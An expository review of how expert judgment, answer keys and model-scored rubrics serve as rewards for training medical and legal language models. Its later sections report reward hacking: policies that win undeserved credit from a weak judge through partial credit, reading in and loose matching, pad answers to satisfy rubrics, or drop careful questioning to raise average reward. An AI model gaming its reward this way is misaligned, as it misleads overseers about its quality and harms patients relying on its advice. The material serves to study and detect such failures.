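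A larger English study, *What gives rise to clinician gut feeling, its influence on management decisions* (Turnbull, Lucas and colleagues, 2018), found much weaker support for gut feeling. It followed 8,394 children with coughs and respiratory infections. Clinicians had a gut feeling about 20% of them, and 1.8% of this group went into hospital within 30 days, compared with 0.7% of the others. The difference nearly disappeared after adjustment for age, wheezing, chest recession (the chest drawing in with each breath) and a few other recorded features (adjusted odds ratio 1.11, interval 0.65 to 1.89). Clinicians still acted on the feeling. When they had it, the odds of an immediate hospital referral were about 13 times as high, and those of an antibiotic prescription about 6 times as high, even after similar adjustments.

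The two studies measured somewhat different things. A gut feeling that clinicians report for one child in five is probably closer to "this child is ill" than to unexplained alarm. Turnbull and colleagues came closer to the Belgian definition when they counted only gut feelings about children the clinician had scored as mildly ill. The odds ratio was then 1.26, with an interval from 0.38 to 4.13, which is too imprecise to confirm the Belgian result or to rule out a useful effect. Their outcome was also broader and included admissions for common illnesses such as croup. For an ordinary childhood cough, relying on a written list of signs would probably lose little. The case for gut feeling is strongest where the signs look reassuring and the danger is rare, but evidence on rare dangers accumulates slowly.

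In hospital emergency departments, gut feeling seems to help most as one input among several. Urbane, Petrosina and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Clinical Signs at Presentation and Clinician's Non-analytical Reasoning in Prediction Models*, fitted two formulas to data on 517 feverish children in Riga, Latvia, and tested them on 188 children at other hospitals. One formula used six clinical signs, and the other used four signs, the clinician's gut feeling, and a "sense of reassurance" that the illness was mild. Given one child with a serious bacterial infection and one without, the signs-only formula ranked the infected child higher 69% of the time, and the second formula did so 75% of the time. *Value of parental concern and clinician's gut feeling*, another emergency-department study, found that reassurance predicted the absence of serious infection, while gut feeling had limited value,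 especially when it came from doctors still in training.

### When experts write down their own criteria

If an expert's scores followed rules the expert could state, giving a model those rules should help it reproduce the scores. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tried this with nine specialists from language-technology research and the IT industry, who had scored business proposals on qualities such as technical validity and innovativeness. For each expert, they edited an 8-billion-parameter model using a few scored examples and a description of the expert, then counted how often its scores on other proposals exactly matched the expert's.

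The match averaged about 29% with only a description of the expert's background. Adding the expert's stated criteria lowered it for seven of the nine experts, left it unchanged for one and raised it for one. The average fell by about 3 points, although almost half of the net loss came from one expert, whose match fell by 13 points. When Lin and colleagues also added the expert's reasons for some example scores, the average was about 5 points below the background-only average.

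Tacit judgment would explain this, but so would other things. The experts wrote down their criteria after scoring, so they may have been rationalizing. The model was small and matched an expert's score less than a third of the time, so it may also handle longer descriptions poorly. Lin and colleagues tried only one model and one editing method. A better test would collect the criteria before scoring and check whether a human colleague could reproduce the scores from them.

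Scored examples sometimes conveyed more than the descriptions did. For one expert, ordinary training on scored examples gave a match of 46%, compared with 20% for editing with the background description. But training gave a better match than editing for only four of the nine experts. The match also depended on the quality being judged. Across the editing runs, it averaged 36% for technical validity, which a reader can mostly judge from the proposal, and 4% for innovativeness, which can't be judged without knowing what already exists.

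### Lawyers who compare and lawyers who score

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of collecting expert judgment. The study used 30 tasks from a professional benchmark of legal work, such as revising an indemnification clause or answering the arguments in a brief. For each task, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote versions at three levels, "excellent", "good" and "intermediate", following instructions that varied six qualities together, including analytical depth, precision and nuance. Fifty-one practicing lawyers judged the versions. On a given task, a lawyer either scored one version from each level against an expert-written rubric or compared the three in pairs.

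Yang and colleagues pooled the lawyers' judgments on each task and compared the resulting ranking with the intended one. On a scale where 1 means the intended order and 0 means no relation to it, rankings from pairwise choices averaged 0.91 and rankings from rubric scores averaged 0.15. A pairwise comparison also took a median of 1.9 minutes, compared with 4.7 for a rubric score.

The gap for a single judgment is much smaller. One lawyer's pairwise choice favored the intended version 66.9% of the time, compared with 54.2% for one lawyer's rubric scores. Each pair of levels received about 17 pairwise judgments per task. If each judgment is independently right 66.9% of the time, a majority of 17 is right about 93% of the time, so pooling turns modest individual accuracy into a nearly perfect ranking. Pooling rubric scores also removes noise, but the result can only approach the ranking that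 the criteria imply. Two versions of different quality earned the same points in about three-quarters of the comparisons on individual criteria, so the rubrics mostly measured things on which the versions did not differ.

It is less clear that the pairwise choices captured tacit judgment. In 99.3% of pairs, the version intended to be better was also longer. To test the effect of length, Yang and colleagues regenerated the weaker version to be longer than the excellent one and had 12 of the lawyers judge 300 such pairs. The excellent version's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. If being longer helps the excellent version as much as being shorter hurts it, its win rate at equal length would be halfway between, at 57.0%. That is not far above the 54.2% for rubric scores, although the two figures come from different sets of comparisons. Some of the extra length may have been useful analysis,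 which lawyers would be right to reward.

Tacit judgment also poorly explains two other results. The advantage of pairwise choices was smallest among the most senior lawyers, who should have the most tacit judgment. It also appeared with all eight language models that Yang and colleagues used as judges, although the models have no experience practicing law. Perhaps comparing two documents is easier than scoring one, for both people and models. Because the instructions changed all six qualities together, the study cannot show how lawyers would weigh a brief that is deep but imprecise, which is where professional judgment might matter most.

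The rubrics' poor result is still a problem for automated rewards. Legal experts wrote them for these tasks and other legal experts reviewed them, yet the scores barely reflected a difference that lawyers could see in two minutes. Training a policy on such scores would do little to encourage deeper analysis. However, a pairwise choice doesn't include reasons, and Nagl prefers rubrics for exams partly because an examiner can check each criterion and a student can contest it.

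### When a formula does better than the expert

Studies have long found that experts' unexplained judgment often performs poorly. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl compared clinicians who weighed information about a person mentally with fixed formulas that added it up. He reviewed about 20 studies of outcomes such as success in training, return to crime and recovery from mental illness. In all but one, the formula did as well as the clinicians or better.

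Later meta-analyses confirmed this on a larger scale. William Grove, David Zald and colleagues gathered 136 comparisons from medicine and psychology in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000). Formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. They clearly beat clinicians in nearly half of the studies and did about equally well in nearly half, and clinicians did clearly better in only eight. Clinicians' experience didn't change the result. Clinicians did worse relative to formulas when the information included an interview, where one might expect intuition to help. In a 2006 meta-analysis, Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues found that formulas were about 13% more accurate.

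In *Man Versus Model of Man* (1970), Lewis Goldberg fitted a simple formula to the diagnoses that each of 29 clinicians had made from a personality test. The formulas predicted the patients' actual diagnoses slightly better than the clinicians did, partly because a formula always gives the same answer to the same case. This is a strong argument for automation, even for people who think that experts know best, because it shows that a machine that copies an expert's average judgment can outperform the expert.

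These studies concern predictions with a checkable outcome, usually from facts that somebody has already selected and recorded. When grading a free-text answer, someone has to notice that a sentence offers false reassurance before a formula can count it. Robyn Dawes, who showed in 1979 that even formulas with equal weights predict well, thought people were still needed to choose and code the variables. This suggests letting a machine add up a rubric's points, but leaves open who should write the criteria and decide whether an answer meets them. The Riga formula similarly took the clinician's unease as an input and used a calculation to weigh it.

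Meehl also saw that a formula can miss a rare but decisive fact. If a formula predicts that a professor will go to the cinema on Friday, and someone learns that he has just broken his leg, anyone would override the formula. But experts tend to think they have found such a fact too often, and the formula does better on average because most of their overrides are mistakes. The methotrexate error does justify an override, but an expert free to override every score would probably also mark down good answers for reasons that matter much less.

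Expert judgment sometimes outperforms formal measures. *Clinical Gestalt to Predict Bacterial Infection and Mortality in Emergency Department Patients* reports that emergency doctors' overall impression predicted bacterial infection more accurately than blood markers of inflammation or two standard scores. However, the scores were designed to measure urgency and the risk of deterioration, so a formula fitted to bacterial infection would be a fairer test. The doctors had only limited success at predicting which patients would die.

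Daniel Kahneman, who studied biased judgment, and Gary Klein, who studied firefighters' intuitions, agreed in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that an expert's intuition deserves trust under two conditions. The situation must contain regular cues to what will happen, and the expert must have had a chance to learn them through long practice with good feedback. Anesthesiologists, for example, see the effects of their decisions within minutes, while radiologists often never learn whether a reading was right. An expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether their intuition is reliable.

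By these conditions, a family doctor's alarm about a child deserves some trust, because the child usually gets better or worse within days. A lawyer's sense that a contract clause is safe deserves less, since most clauses never reach a court. An expert who grades a model's answers usually gets no feedback about what a patient or client did next. How much to trust those ratings depends on whether skill from the clinic or the law office carries over to judging text, and for some of the six kinds of judgment it may not.

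### Noise or legitimate difference

Experts also contradict one another and sometimes themselves. Lin and colleagues asked their experts to rescore some proposals after about three months. Only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, and the rest moved by one point. The sample may have been tiny, since all the reported shares are multiples of one eighth. Still, such changes are noise in a reward unless the expert had learned something in between.

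Averaging experts' scores reduces noise, but not all disagreement is noise. Suppose half of a group of lawyers prefer a firm settlement letter and half prefer a conciliatory one, each for good reasons. Each lawyer gives the preferred letter 0.9, the other 0.3, and a bland compromise 0.65. The firm and conciliatory letters both average 0.6, so training on the average reward would favor the compromise, which nobody thought was best. An expert panel would do better to record that there are two good answers.

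High agreement between panels doesn't show whether their members differ through carelessness or conviction. In a 1968 study that Nagl cites, a single American law professor's grades had a reliability of 0.58, while the mean of 17 professors' grades had a reliability of 0.96. Averaging would produce that rise in either case.

Discussion is a better test of whether a disagreement is a misreading or a considered difference, because a misreading should disappear when a colleague points it out, while a considered difference may not. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) ran something close to this test with ten AI safety researchers, who judged research proposals written by a model. Four researchers scored each group of proposals alone, discussed their differences in pairs and revised their scores. The study measured how often one researcher's preference matched those of the other pair, who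 had not heard that researcher's discussion. Agreement before discussion was 53%, barely above chance. Discussion alone did not raise it, but it reached 68% among the revised preferences that researchers held with strong confidence. In the transcripts, some disagreements came from misreading a proposal and others from different views on whether a technique would work.

Baig and colleagues used the confident, revised judgments to build a test of 92 pairs in which one proposal was clearly better. They estimate that another researcher would agree with the labels 77% of the time. The best model they tested, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and no other model was clearly above chance. One reason was that models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question in its prompt, despite advice against this in their rubric. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, the models'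 accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs written for the same prompt. General ability did not seem to help much, since Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance despite being among the best models on general benchmarks for AI agents.

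## Training on answer keys in medicine

An answer key avoids the difficulty of writing criteria because it records only an expert's conclusion, such as an option letter, a number or a one-word label. Medicine has many sources of such answers, including licensing exams, imaging guidelines and the formulas behind clinical risk scores, and a program can match a response to them in a fraction of a second. But an answer key leaves out whatever the expert noticed while reaching the conclusion, as the one-word key for the warfarin question did.

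### Gains from keys, vocabularies and self-scoring

Three recent projects cover much of the range of approaches. *InfiMed2* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on the answers to exam questions and questions about medical images. *Ontology Concept Overlap as a Training Signal* (Tanna and Jindal, 2026) rewarded answers for naming the same medical concepts as a reference answer. *Rewarding Reasoning, Not Answers* (Fan, Pu and colleagues, 2026) used no reference answers and based its reward on either a majority vote among the trained model's own answers or a second model that scores reasoning.

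| Reward | Model | Test | Comparison | With this reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam and image-question key | InfiMed2-4B | Mean of five image-question tests | 64.8% before this training | 66.7% |
| Concept overlap plus a model judge | Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | 500 licensing-exam questions | 68.0% with supervised training | 70.0% |
| Majority vote | Llama-3.1-8B | Mean of four multiple-choice tests | 63.5% untrained | 67.1% |
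| Scores for each reasoning step | Llama-3.1-8B | Mean of the same four tests | 63.5% untrained | 74.0% |

Training on the exam key raised all five test scores, by between 0.7 and 3.6 points. Zhu and colleagues favored questions that the policy answered correctly in three to five of eight attempts, because GRPO needs both good and bad answers to compare. They caution that a correct choice can rest on faulty medical reasoning, which test scores do not reveal, and suggest having experts assess the reasoning as well.

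Using a medical guideline's reasoning and cited studies, as well as its final labels, can help a model learn. In *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Reasoning*, a Llama-3.1-8B model rewarded only for the right appropriateness label and the right format reached a macro F1 of 33.5%. (This score weights the three possible labels equally, and always choosing the most common one would give about 26%.) Showing the model abstracts of the studies that the guideline cites raised the score to 45.6%. Also rewarding the model for reasoning similar to the guideline's raised it to 51.6%. For each sentence of reasoning that radiology panels had written in the guideline, a program finds the most similar sentence in the model's reasoning. It then averages the similarities and adds the result to the reward only if the label is correct. This lets the model learn from the panels' justifications, though sentence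 similarity can still miss a logical error.

Tanna and Jindal used the Unified Medical Language System, a vocabulary that gives "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" the same identifier but keeps heparin and warfarin apart. A program extracts the identifiers from the policy's answer and from the reference, and the reward is

$$R = \frac{2 \times \text{shared concepts}}{\text{concepts in answer} + \text{concepts in reference}}$$

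Concept overlap catches a wrong drug from the right class, an error that is easy to miss in fluent writing. But "ibuprofen is safe with warfarin" and "ibuprofen is not safe with warfarin" name the same concepts and could earn the same reward. The model trained with concept overlap but without the judge scored only 59.2%, versus 56.0% for the untrained model. The combined reward did better, but its two-point lead over supervised training could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41).

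Two details make this result harder to interpret. The judge's part of the reward measures the judge's certainty, so the published formula gives full credit even when the judge is certain that an answer should score zero. The accuracy figures also cannot be the verbatim matches that Tanna and Jindal describe, because the answers' average word overlap with the references was only 0.20.

### Why the majority vote is weaker on multiple choice

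Fan and colleagues found that the majority vote mostly made the policy's answers more consistent with each other. Single answers became slightly more accurate, but the accuracy of the majority answer did not improve. To test whether medicine was the problem, they trained the same model on contest mathematics questions in two formats. Accuracy rose steadily when the model wrote its own answers, but rose and then collapsed when it chose among four options.

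The number of possible answers explains the difference. In a hypothetical example, the policy answers a question 16 times and is right only twice. In free text, three of the wrong answers might match while the other eleven all differ, so the majority vote would reward three wrong answers. With four options, the fourteen wrong answers must fall on three options, so at least five match and are rewarded. *MedZERO* assigns free-text answers to a short list of options before it counts votes, so it could have the same problem, which makes its bonus for retrieved evidence more important.

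Scoring the reasoning instead of taking a vote avoids this, because an answer's score no longer depends on how many other answers agree with it. Fan and colleagues used Med-PRM, a medical model that estimates the probability that each reasoning step is correct, and took the lowest score as the reward. If the reward is the mean, extra easy steps can raise it without fixing a bad one. An answer with three steps at 0.9 and one at 0.2 has a mean of about 0.73, and six more steps at 0.9 would raise the mean to 0.83. When Fan and colleagues rewarded the mean, the policy reached nearly the maximum reward while its accuracy fell. *MAPLE* (2026) keeps the vote but gives less weight to answers with poorly scored reasoning.

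Both methods still depend on expert work, though neither needs new labels. Med-PRM's training used clinical guidelines and medical literature, and Fan and colleagues' policy presumably learned some of that knowledge from Med-PRM's scores.

In *Self-Rewarded Reinforcement Learning for Better-Structured Medical Explanations in Small Language Models*, Mishra, Awasthi and colleagues (2026) left medical content out of the reward. They rewarded Mistral-7B for longer answers (up to 50 words), varied vocabulary and sentence punctuation. The average answer grew from 34 to 63 tokens, or word pieces. On five sample questions, the new answers looked better organized and gave clearer advice about when to seek urgent care, and Mishra and colleagues saw no obvious loss of accuracy. But a dangerous answer of the same length and variety would have received the same reward, so the accuracy of the answers depended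 on the medical knowledge already in the model.

### An answer key that was often wrong

Exam boards at least review their answer keys, but developers who want more questions than exams provide often have a model write the key. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik and colleagues, 2025) examines what can go wrong, using MedCalc-Bench, a widely used test of whether a model can calculate clinical scores from a written patient note. The benchmark has 10,053 training questions and 1,047 test questions, covers 55 calculators, and accepts numerical answers within 5% of the label.

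Models did much of the labeling. GPT-3.5 matched patient notes to calculators, GPT-4 extracted the necessary values from each note, and scripts written by the benchmark's creators turned the values into scores. The creators reviewed the test questions by hand, but three kinds of error survived:

- Wrong value from the note. A man with severe acid build-up in his blood had a hemoglobin of 17.1 g/dL, and GPT-4 recorded this as his albumin, a level that is physiologically impossible. His anion gap, which is sodium minus chloride and bicarbonate, was 136 − 101 − 5 = 30, far above normal. Adjusting it for the false albumin value produced a label of −2.75. The note gives no albumin value, so nobody could calculate the adjusted score.
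- Faulty scoring rule. The script for the Glasgow Coma Scale, which rates consciousness from a patient's eye, speech and movement responses, counted one value twice. This inflated the score, and a higher score means a more alert patient.
- Question that does not fit the patient. One calculator adjusts a sodium reading for high blood sugar. The benchmark applied it to a woman whose blood sugar was 33 mg/dL, which is dangerously low, and "corrected" her sodium from 141 to 139.4.

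Ye and colleagues checked the labels in three phases. They began with an audit by Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had web search and was given each test label with the values and rules behind it. Five copies of the model checked every label, and at least four of the five flagged 279 labels, or 26.6%, as wrong. A physician picked seven of these from his own specialty and agreed with the model on all seven.

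In the next phase, five more copies calculated each score from scratch. They saw only the note and the question, but they could search, run code, and answer "unknown". A new label generally required four matching answers, which the copies produced for 887 of the 1,047 test questions. The new label was a number more than 5% away from the original in 220 cases and "unknown" in 66. Together these make up 27.3% of the test.

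Three physicians who co-wrote the study then calculated the answers to 50 of these 286 disputed questions. One physician worked on each question, usually without seeing either label. Their answers matched the recomputed label on 37 questions and the original label on 10.

Ye and colleagues describe 27% as a minimum because the 160 questions on which the copies could not agree are probably harder and may contain more errors. However, the physicians supported the original label in a fifth of the disputed cases, which suggests the figure should be adjusted downward. If that held for all 286, about 229 of the original labels would be wrong, or 22% of the test, plus any errors among the questions on which the copies could not agree or both label sets were wrong.

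Some disagreements had no single right answer. Many notes cover weeks of a patient's care, and the question does not state whether to calculate the score at admission, at the worst point or at discharge. Official rules also change. For example, 80 mg of methadone a day counts as 960 mg of morphine under the older US guidance and 376 mg under the current guidance. An answer key with only one of these numbers marks the other wrong, although a doctor could defend either by naming the guidance.

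The faulty key also made good models look worse. Four leading models from early 2026 scored between 62.5% and 69.4% against the original labels, and Ye and colleagues estimate that these scores understate the models' accuracy by 16 to 23 points. Earlier results from answer-key training on the benchmark, such as 57.6% for a model built on Qwen2.5-7B, almost certainly used the same labels.

### Training the same model on both keys

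To see how the errors affected training, Ye and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3-8B with GRPO on the same 4,593 questions, in the same order and with the same settings. They rewarded one copy for matching the original labels and the other for matching the recomputed ones.

| Test | Before training | Original labels | Recomputed labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 disputed cases, graded against the physicians' answers | 28% | 38.4% | 51.9% |
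| All 887 relabeled cases, graded against the recomputed labels | not given | 62.6% | 71.4% |

The model still learned something from the faulty key, as expected if the original labels were right often enough to keep J above zero. On the disputed cases, the copy trained on the original labels was right more often than the labels themselves, which matched the physicians only 20% of the time. Some of the errors, such as mistaking hemoglobin for albumin in one note, were probably too irregular for the policy to learn and repeat. A faulty script is more dangerous because it can make the same mistake whenever its calculator is used.

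The 13.5-point difference on the disputed cases, or about seven cases out of 50, is close to a worst case because Ye and colleagues picked those cases for their disagreement. The published 95% interval, 10.6 to 16.6 points, looks too narrow for so few cases and seems mainly to reflect variation between versions of the model saved during training. The larger test is less sensitive to individual cases, but it includes the same 50, and its grading key came from the same process as the better training key. Any tendency in Gemini's answers that the second copy learned would therefore count as correct. However, the recomputed labels gave better results on this test under all nine combinations of training settings that Ye and colleagues tried.

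Little of the gain carried over to related tests. The copy trained on recomputed labels scored about 0.9 points higher on average across a set of licensing-exam questions and two later revisions of MedCalc-Bench.

No doctor labeled any of the training questions, and both keys relied on models. The better key came from a newer model that had a search tool and a calculator, and questions were discarded when copies of the model disagreed. The physicians supplied the evidence about which key to trust. Without them, Ye and colleagues would have known only that two automated methods disagreed on about a quarter of the test. More votes from Gemini could not have shown which key was better, because copies of one model can all misread a scoring rule in the same way. Fifty answers were enough only because the result was so lopsided, and they would not have been enough to choose between two keys of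 similar quality. Of the 50 recomputed labels, 13 still disagreed with the physician.

### Abstention as a missing label

The original labels for the disputed questions never included "unknown", even where the score was impossible to calculate. Rewarding the policy against such a key trains it to guess by inventing missing values, such as the albumin level. Once "unknown" can be the correct label, the policy does better to abstain whenever "unknown" is more likely than its best guess to match the key.

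This could account for much of the improvement. Of the 887 recomputed test labels, 66 are "unknown". If one copy never abstained on these questions and the other always did, that would account for 7.4 points of the 8.7-point gap. The true contribution must be smaller, since neither copy would be so consistent. Ye and colleagues recommend relabeling unanswerable questions instead of deleting them. They also want models to abstain rarely on ordinary cases, because a system that refers every case to a doctor saves no time.

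Other automated rewards have the same gap. In *MedZERO*, an answer that fits none of the listed options gets no reward for agreement, so "the record does not show this" would normally earn nothing. Fan and colleagues gave zero reward to any response without a readable final choice. That is harmless on an exam, where one option is always correct, but it is poor training for reading a patient's record, which may not contain the answer. *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Reasoning* left out cases on which the guideline panels had reached no consensus, so its policy was never given a question where the best answer was that experts disagree.

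An "unknown" label covers notes that lack the necessary information. If the note contains that information, "unknown" is marked wrong, however uncertain the policy is. Encouraging the policy to answer "unknown" when it is uncertain requires a penalty for wrong answers. If a correct answer earns 1, "unknown" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses 3, then answering has a higher expected reward than "unknown" only when the policy has more than a 75% chance of being right. Somebody has to choose the size of that penalty, and it should presumably be higher for a methotrexate dose than for a body mass index.

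### Deciding what to ask and when to act

A patient note is fixed, so the most a policy can do about a missing value is point it out. A doctor with a patient can ask. Murphy and Saenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, studied how rewards affect this choice by training MedGemma-4B, a medical model with 4 billion parameters, on simulated patients. At each turn the model either asks whether one finding is present or commits to an action, which ends the case. The outcome-only reward is

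$$R = U(\mu, a) - 0.03\,n$$

where $U(\mu,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ when the patient's hidden condition is $\mu$, and $n$ is the number of questions. Murphy and Saenz wrote these values by hand, and no clinical expert validated them. They also set the probability of every condition and finding, which let them calculate the best possible strategy exactly.

In the main task, patients have chest or abdominal pain, and the model can ask about 18 findings before choosing among five actions. The table gives averages over three training runs, except for the untrained model. "Solved" means at least one of 12 attempts came within 0.03 of the best strategy's reward.

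| Training | Average reward | High-risk reward | Moderate cases solved | Questions per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.251 | 0.160 | 26% | 2.5 |
| Outcome only | 0.285 | 0.098 | 38% | 1.8 |
| Outcome plus credit for informative questions | 0.313 | 0.157 | 67% | 2.1 |

Training only on outcomes raised the model's average reward, but the model asked fewer questions and did worse on high-risk patients. In one emergency case with abdominal pain, the best strategy is to ask about four findings and start emergency treatment, which earns a reward of 0.83. The trained model most often asked one question and admitted the patient, which earned 0.17.

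The strategy that maximizes the reward asks about 3.9 questions per case, but the model first learned to ask fewer because that was an easier way to raise the reward. Dropping a question always avoids a 0.03 penalty, whereas asking one helps only if the answer changes the action and the model has already learned to use it. Rare emergencies also have little effect on the average reward. Losing 0.66 on 2 patients out of 60 lowers it by 0.022, less than the 0.03 gained by asking every patient one question fewer.

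Credit for informative questions addresses this by rewarding a question as soon as its answer reduces uncertainty about the patient's condition. Murphy and Saenz measured uncertainty by entropy, $H$, which is zero when the condition is certain and highest when all conditions are equally likely. The training reward becomes

$$R_{\text{train}} = R + \lambda \sum_t (H_{t-1} - H_t)$$

where $H_t$ is the uncertainty after question $t$ and $\lambda$ sets the size of the credit. Repeating a question earns nothing. The credit applied only during training, so the improvement in the table is an improvement on the original reward.

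The best evidence for the credit comes from the 35 moderate cases, where the share solved rose from 38% to 67%. The high-risk results are much weaker evidence because the held-out set contained only two such cases. The untrained model and all three runs with credit solved the same one, while one of the three outcome-only runs did not solve it. Even with the credit, the model asked about half as many questions as the best strategy.

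Murphy and Saenz also tried training the asking and the acting separately. At one point in training, this version solved both high-risk cases, but they had picked that point using the test cases, and by the end it solved only one. It asked roughly five questions per case, and at the earlier point it had already begun to spend too long questioning patients who had nothing seriously wrong.

The right amount of credit depended on the task. For choosing a dose of blood thinner, the best strategy used about 2.8 questions. The model asked 1.4 with no credit, 2.7 with $\lambda$ at 0.1 and 4.1 with $\lambda$ at 0.2. Asking the right number of questions did not raise the average reward in this task, probably because the best fixed choice was already nearly as good as the best strategy.

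The clearest loss came in a third task, reviewing requests for repeat prescriptions, where the model first learned from examples of careful questioning. Outcome-only training then cut its questions from 2.8 to 1.3 per case. Its average reward rose from 0.318 to 0.431, but its reward for high-risk patients fell from 0.195 to 0.032. Giving credit for informative questions barely helped, with a final high-risk reward of 0.043. This was a single run with seven high-risk cases, but it shows that average reward can rise while a model loses a careful habit.

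Reinforcement learning also did poorly at teaching habits that were missing from the examples. When Murphy and Saenz removed every high-risk patient from the examples for the chest and abdominal pain task, the model never chose emergency treatment in any sampled attempt, so further training had nothing to reinforce. When they kept 30% of the high-risk examples, the model chose emergency treatment in 21% of attempts, but neither kind of training on questions made it do so reliably.

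No clinician scored the questions, so part of what outcome-only training lost could be recovered automatically. But the calculation requires the probability of each finding under each condition, and in a real clinic people would have to estimate those probabilities from data or experience. Scoring by entropy also rewards any reduction in uncertainty, whether or not it affects treatment. A question that distinguished two harmless viruses would earn credit even if the patient needed only rest in either case.

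## Training on rubrics scored by a model

A rubric can cover more than a conclusion or a single habit, and it can penalize faults as well as reward good qualities. The weighted sum from the warfarin example extends to faults by giving them negative weights:

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_i>0} w_i c_i + \sum_{w_i<0} |w_i|(1-c_i)}{\sum_i |w_i|}$$

An answer earns the weight of every listed quality it has and every listed fault it avoids, as a share of the total weight.

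Adding up verdicts lets an answer make up for one serious omission with several small merits. Suppose a man writes that his right arm went weak for ten minutes this morning and now feels normal. This may have been a mini-stroke, which can come hours or days before a full stroke, so he needs emergency care. A short answer tells him so. A long answer mentions the possibility, suggests a routine appointment and adds plenty of sensible advice. The rubric and its weights are invented:

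| Criterion | Weight | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends him to an emergency department now | 10 | yes | no |
| Says it may have been a mini-stroke | 4 | yes | yes |
| Mentions a trapped nerve as another possible cause | 4 | no | yes |
| Suggests noting when the weakness began and ended | 4 | no | yes |
| Suggests measuring his blood pressure | 4 | no | yes |
| Advises him not to smoke | 4 | no | yes |
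| Reward | | 14/30 = 0.47 | 20/30 = 0.67 |

If these were the only two answers in the group, GRPO would make the long one more likely. An answer that did all six things would score 1.00, so the reward favors adding the referral. But the policy has to recognize an emergency to earn those 10 points, and it can earn the other 20 without doing so. A legal checklist has the same weakness if a clear summary of the facts in a letter can offset a missed filing deadline.

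### When the judge gives credit by mistake

Even a good rubric depends on the model that applies it. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 12,500 medical questions, each with its own rubric, and ran a parallel experiment in science. They trained separately with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers against the same rubrics but did not influence training. On the medical answers the model gave before this training, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of criteria and the strong judge on 92%.

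Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues picked out the criteria that the training judge now credited but had not credited 25 steps earlier. They counted a new credit as exploitation if all three panel members rejected it:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\text{weight of new credits that the whole panel rejects}}{\text{weight of all new credits}}$$

With the weak judge, this rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. Under the weak judge, the rate rose about as much for medical policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters as for the smaller policy.

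Some of that rise may reflect slower learning. When a policy runs out of real improvements, the judge's ordinary mistakes make up more of the new credit. But in medicine, the panel's average reward rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then slipped to 0.36, while the weak judge's reward kept climbing. The policy was therefore also getting better at earning undeserved credit. On HealthBench, the weak-judge policy peaked at 29.3% and ended at 27.7%, while the strong-judge policy ended at 31.6%. Each policy's results come from a single training run.

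A model then sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by the type of mistake (the examples are constructed):

- Partial credit, 36%. The criterion asks for several things and the judge accepts some of them. "Names three warning signs of a stroke" passes with two.
- Reading in, 35%. The judge credits something the answer only implies. "Don't ignore this" passes as an instruction to go to an emergency department.
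- Loose matching, 29%. The judge accepts the right topic instead of the right claim. A remark that high blood pressure is common passes as advice to measure it.

The strong judge made about a seventh as many of these mistakes, but in nearly the same proportions. A better model of the same kind therefore seems to make fewer errors, but in the same places.

The panel is a stand-in for experts. The strong training judge scored 80.2 and the weak judge 76.3 when compared with about 3,200 verdicts by medical experts, on a measure of agreement that weights passes and fails equally. The panel members scored between 79.7 and 80.9, about the same as the strong judge, so some of the 15% to 21% may be the panel's mistakes rather than the judge's.

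### A warning signal from the policy itself

Three leading models are expensive to run at every checkpoint. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper warning signal, the self-internalization gap, which needs only the policy and the rubric. The policy answers each question with the rubric in its prompt. It then computes how probable each of those answers is with and without the rubric:

$$\Delta = \text{mean}\left[\frac{\log \pi(o \mid x) - \log \pi(o \mid x, C)}{\text{length of } o}\right]$$

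Here $x$ is the question, $C$ is the rubric, $o$ is the answer and $\pi$ gives the policy's probabilities. The gap is normally negative, because an answer written for a rubric is less likely without it. The gap moves toward zero as the policy learns to meet the rubric without being given it. If the gap stops moving toward zero while the reward keeps rising, the policy is probably exploiting the judge.

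The gap worked well for this purpose. Its correlation with the panel's reward was between 0.91 and 0.97 in all four runs, and the two always peaked within 100 steps of each other. In the weak-judge medical run, both peaked at step 250, while the training reward gave no reason to stop. But the gap only measures how well the policy has absorbed the rubric. With the strong judge, it kept improving until the end of training, although by then the policy's answers had become worse in ways the rubric didn't measure.

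### Why judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model

Mahmoud and colleagues found this second problem by having the panel compare answers from before and after the strong-judge medical run. With the rubric in hand, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions. Without it, the same three models preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. Their average ratings without the rubric, from 1 to 7, show what had changed:

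| Quality | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to criteria that an answer meets by including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a type of formatting. Only 8.6% went to avoiding faults, and less than half of that required the judge to check whether the answer was true. Listing the facts that belong in an answer is much easier than listing every way it could mislead.

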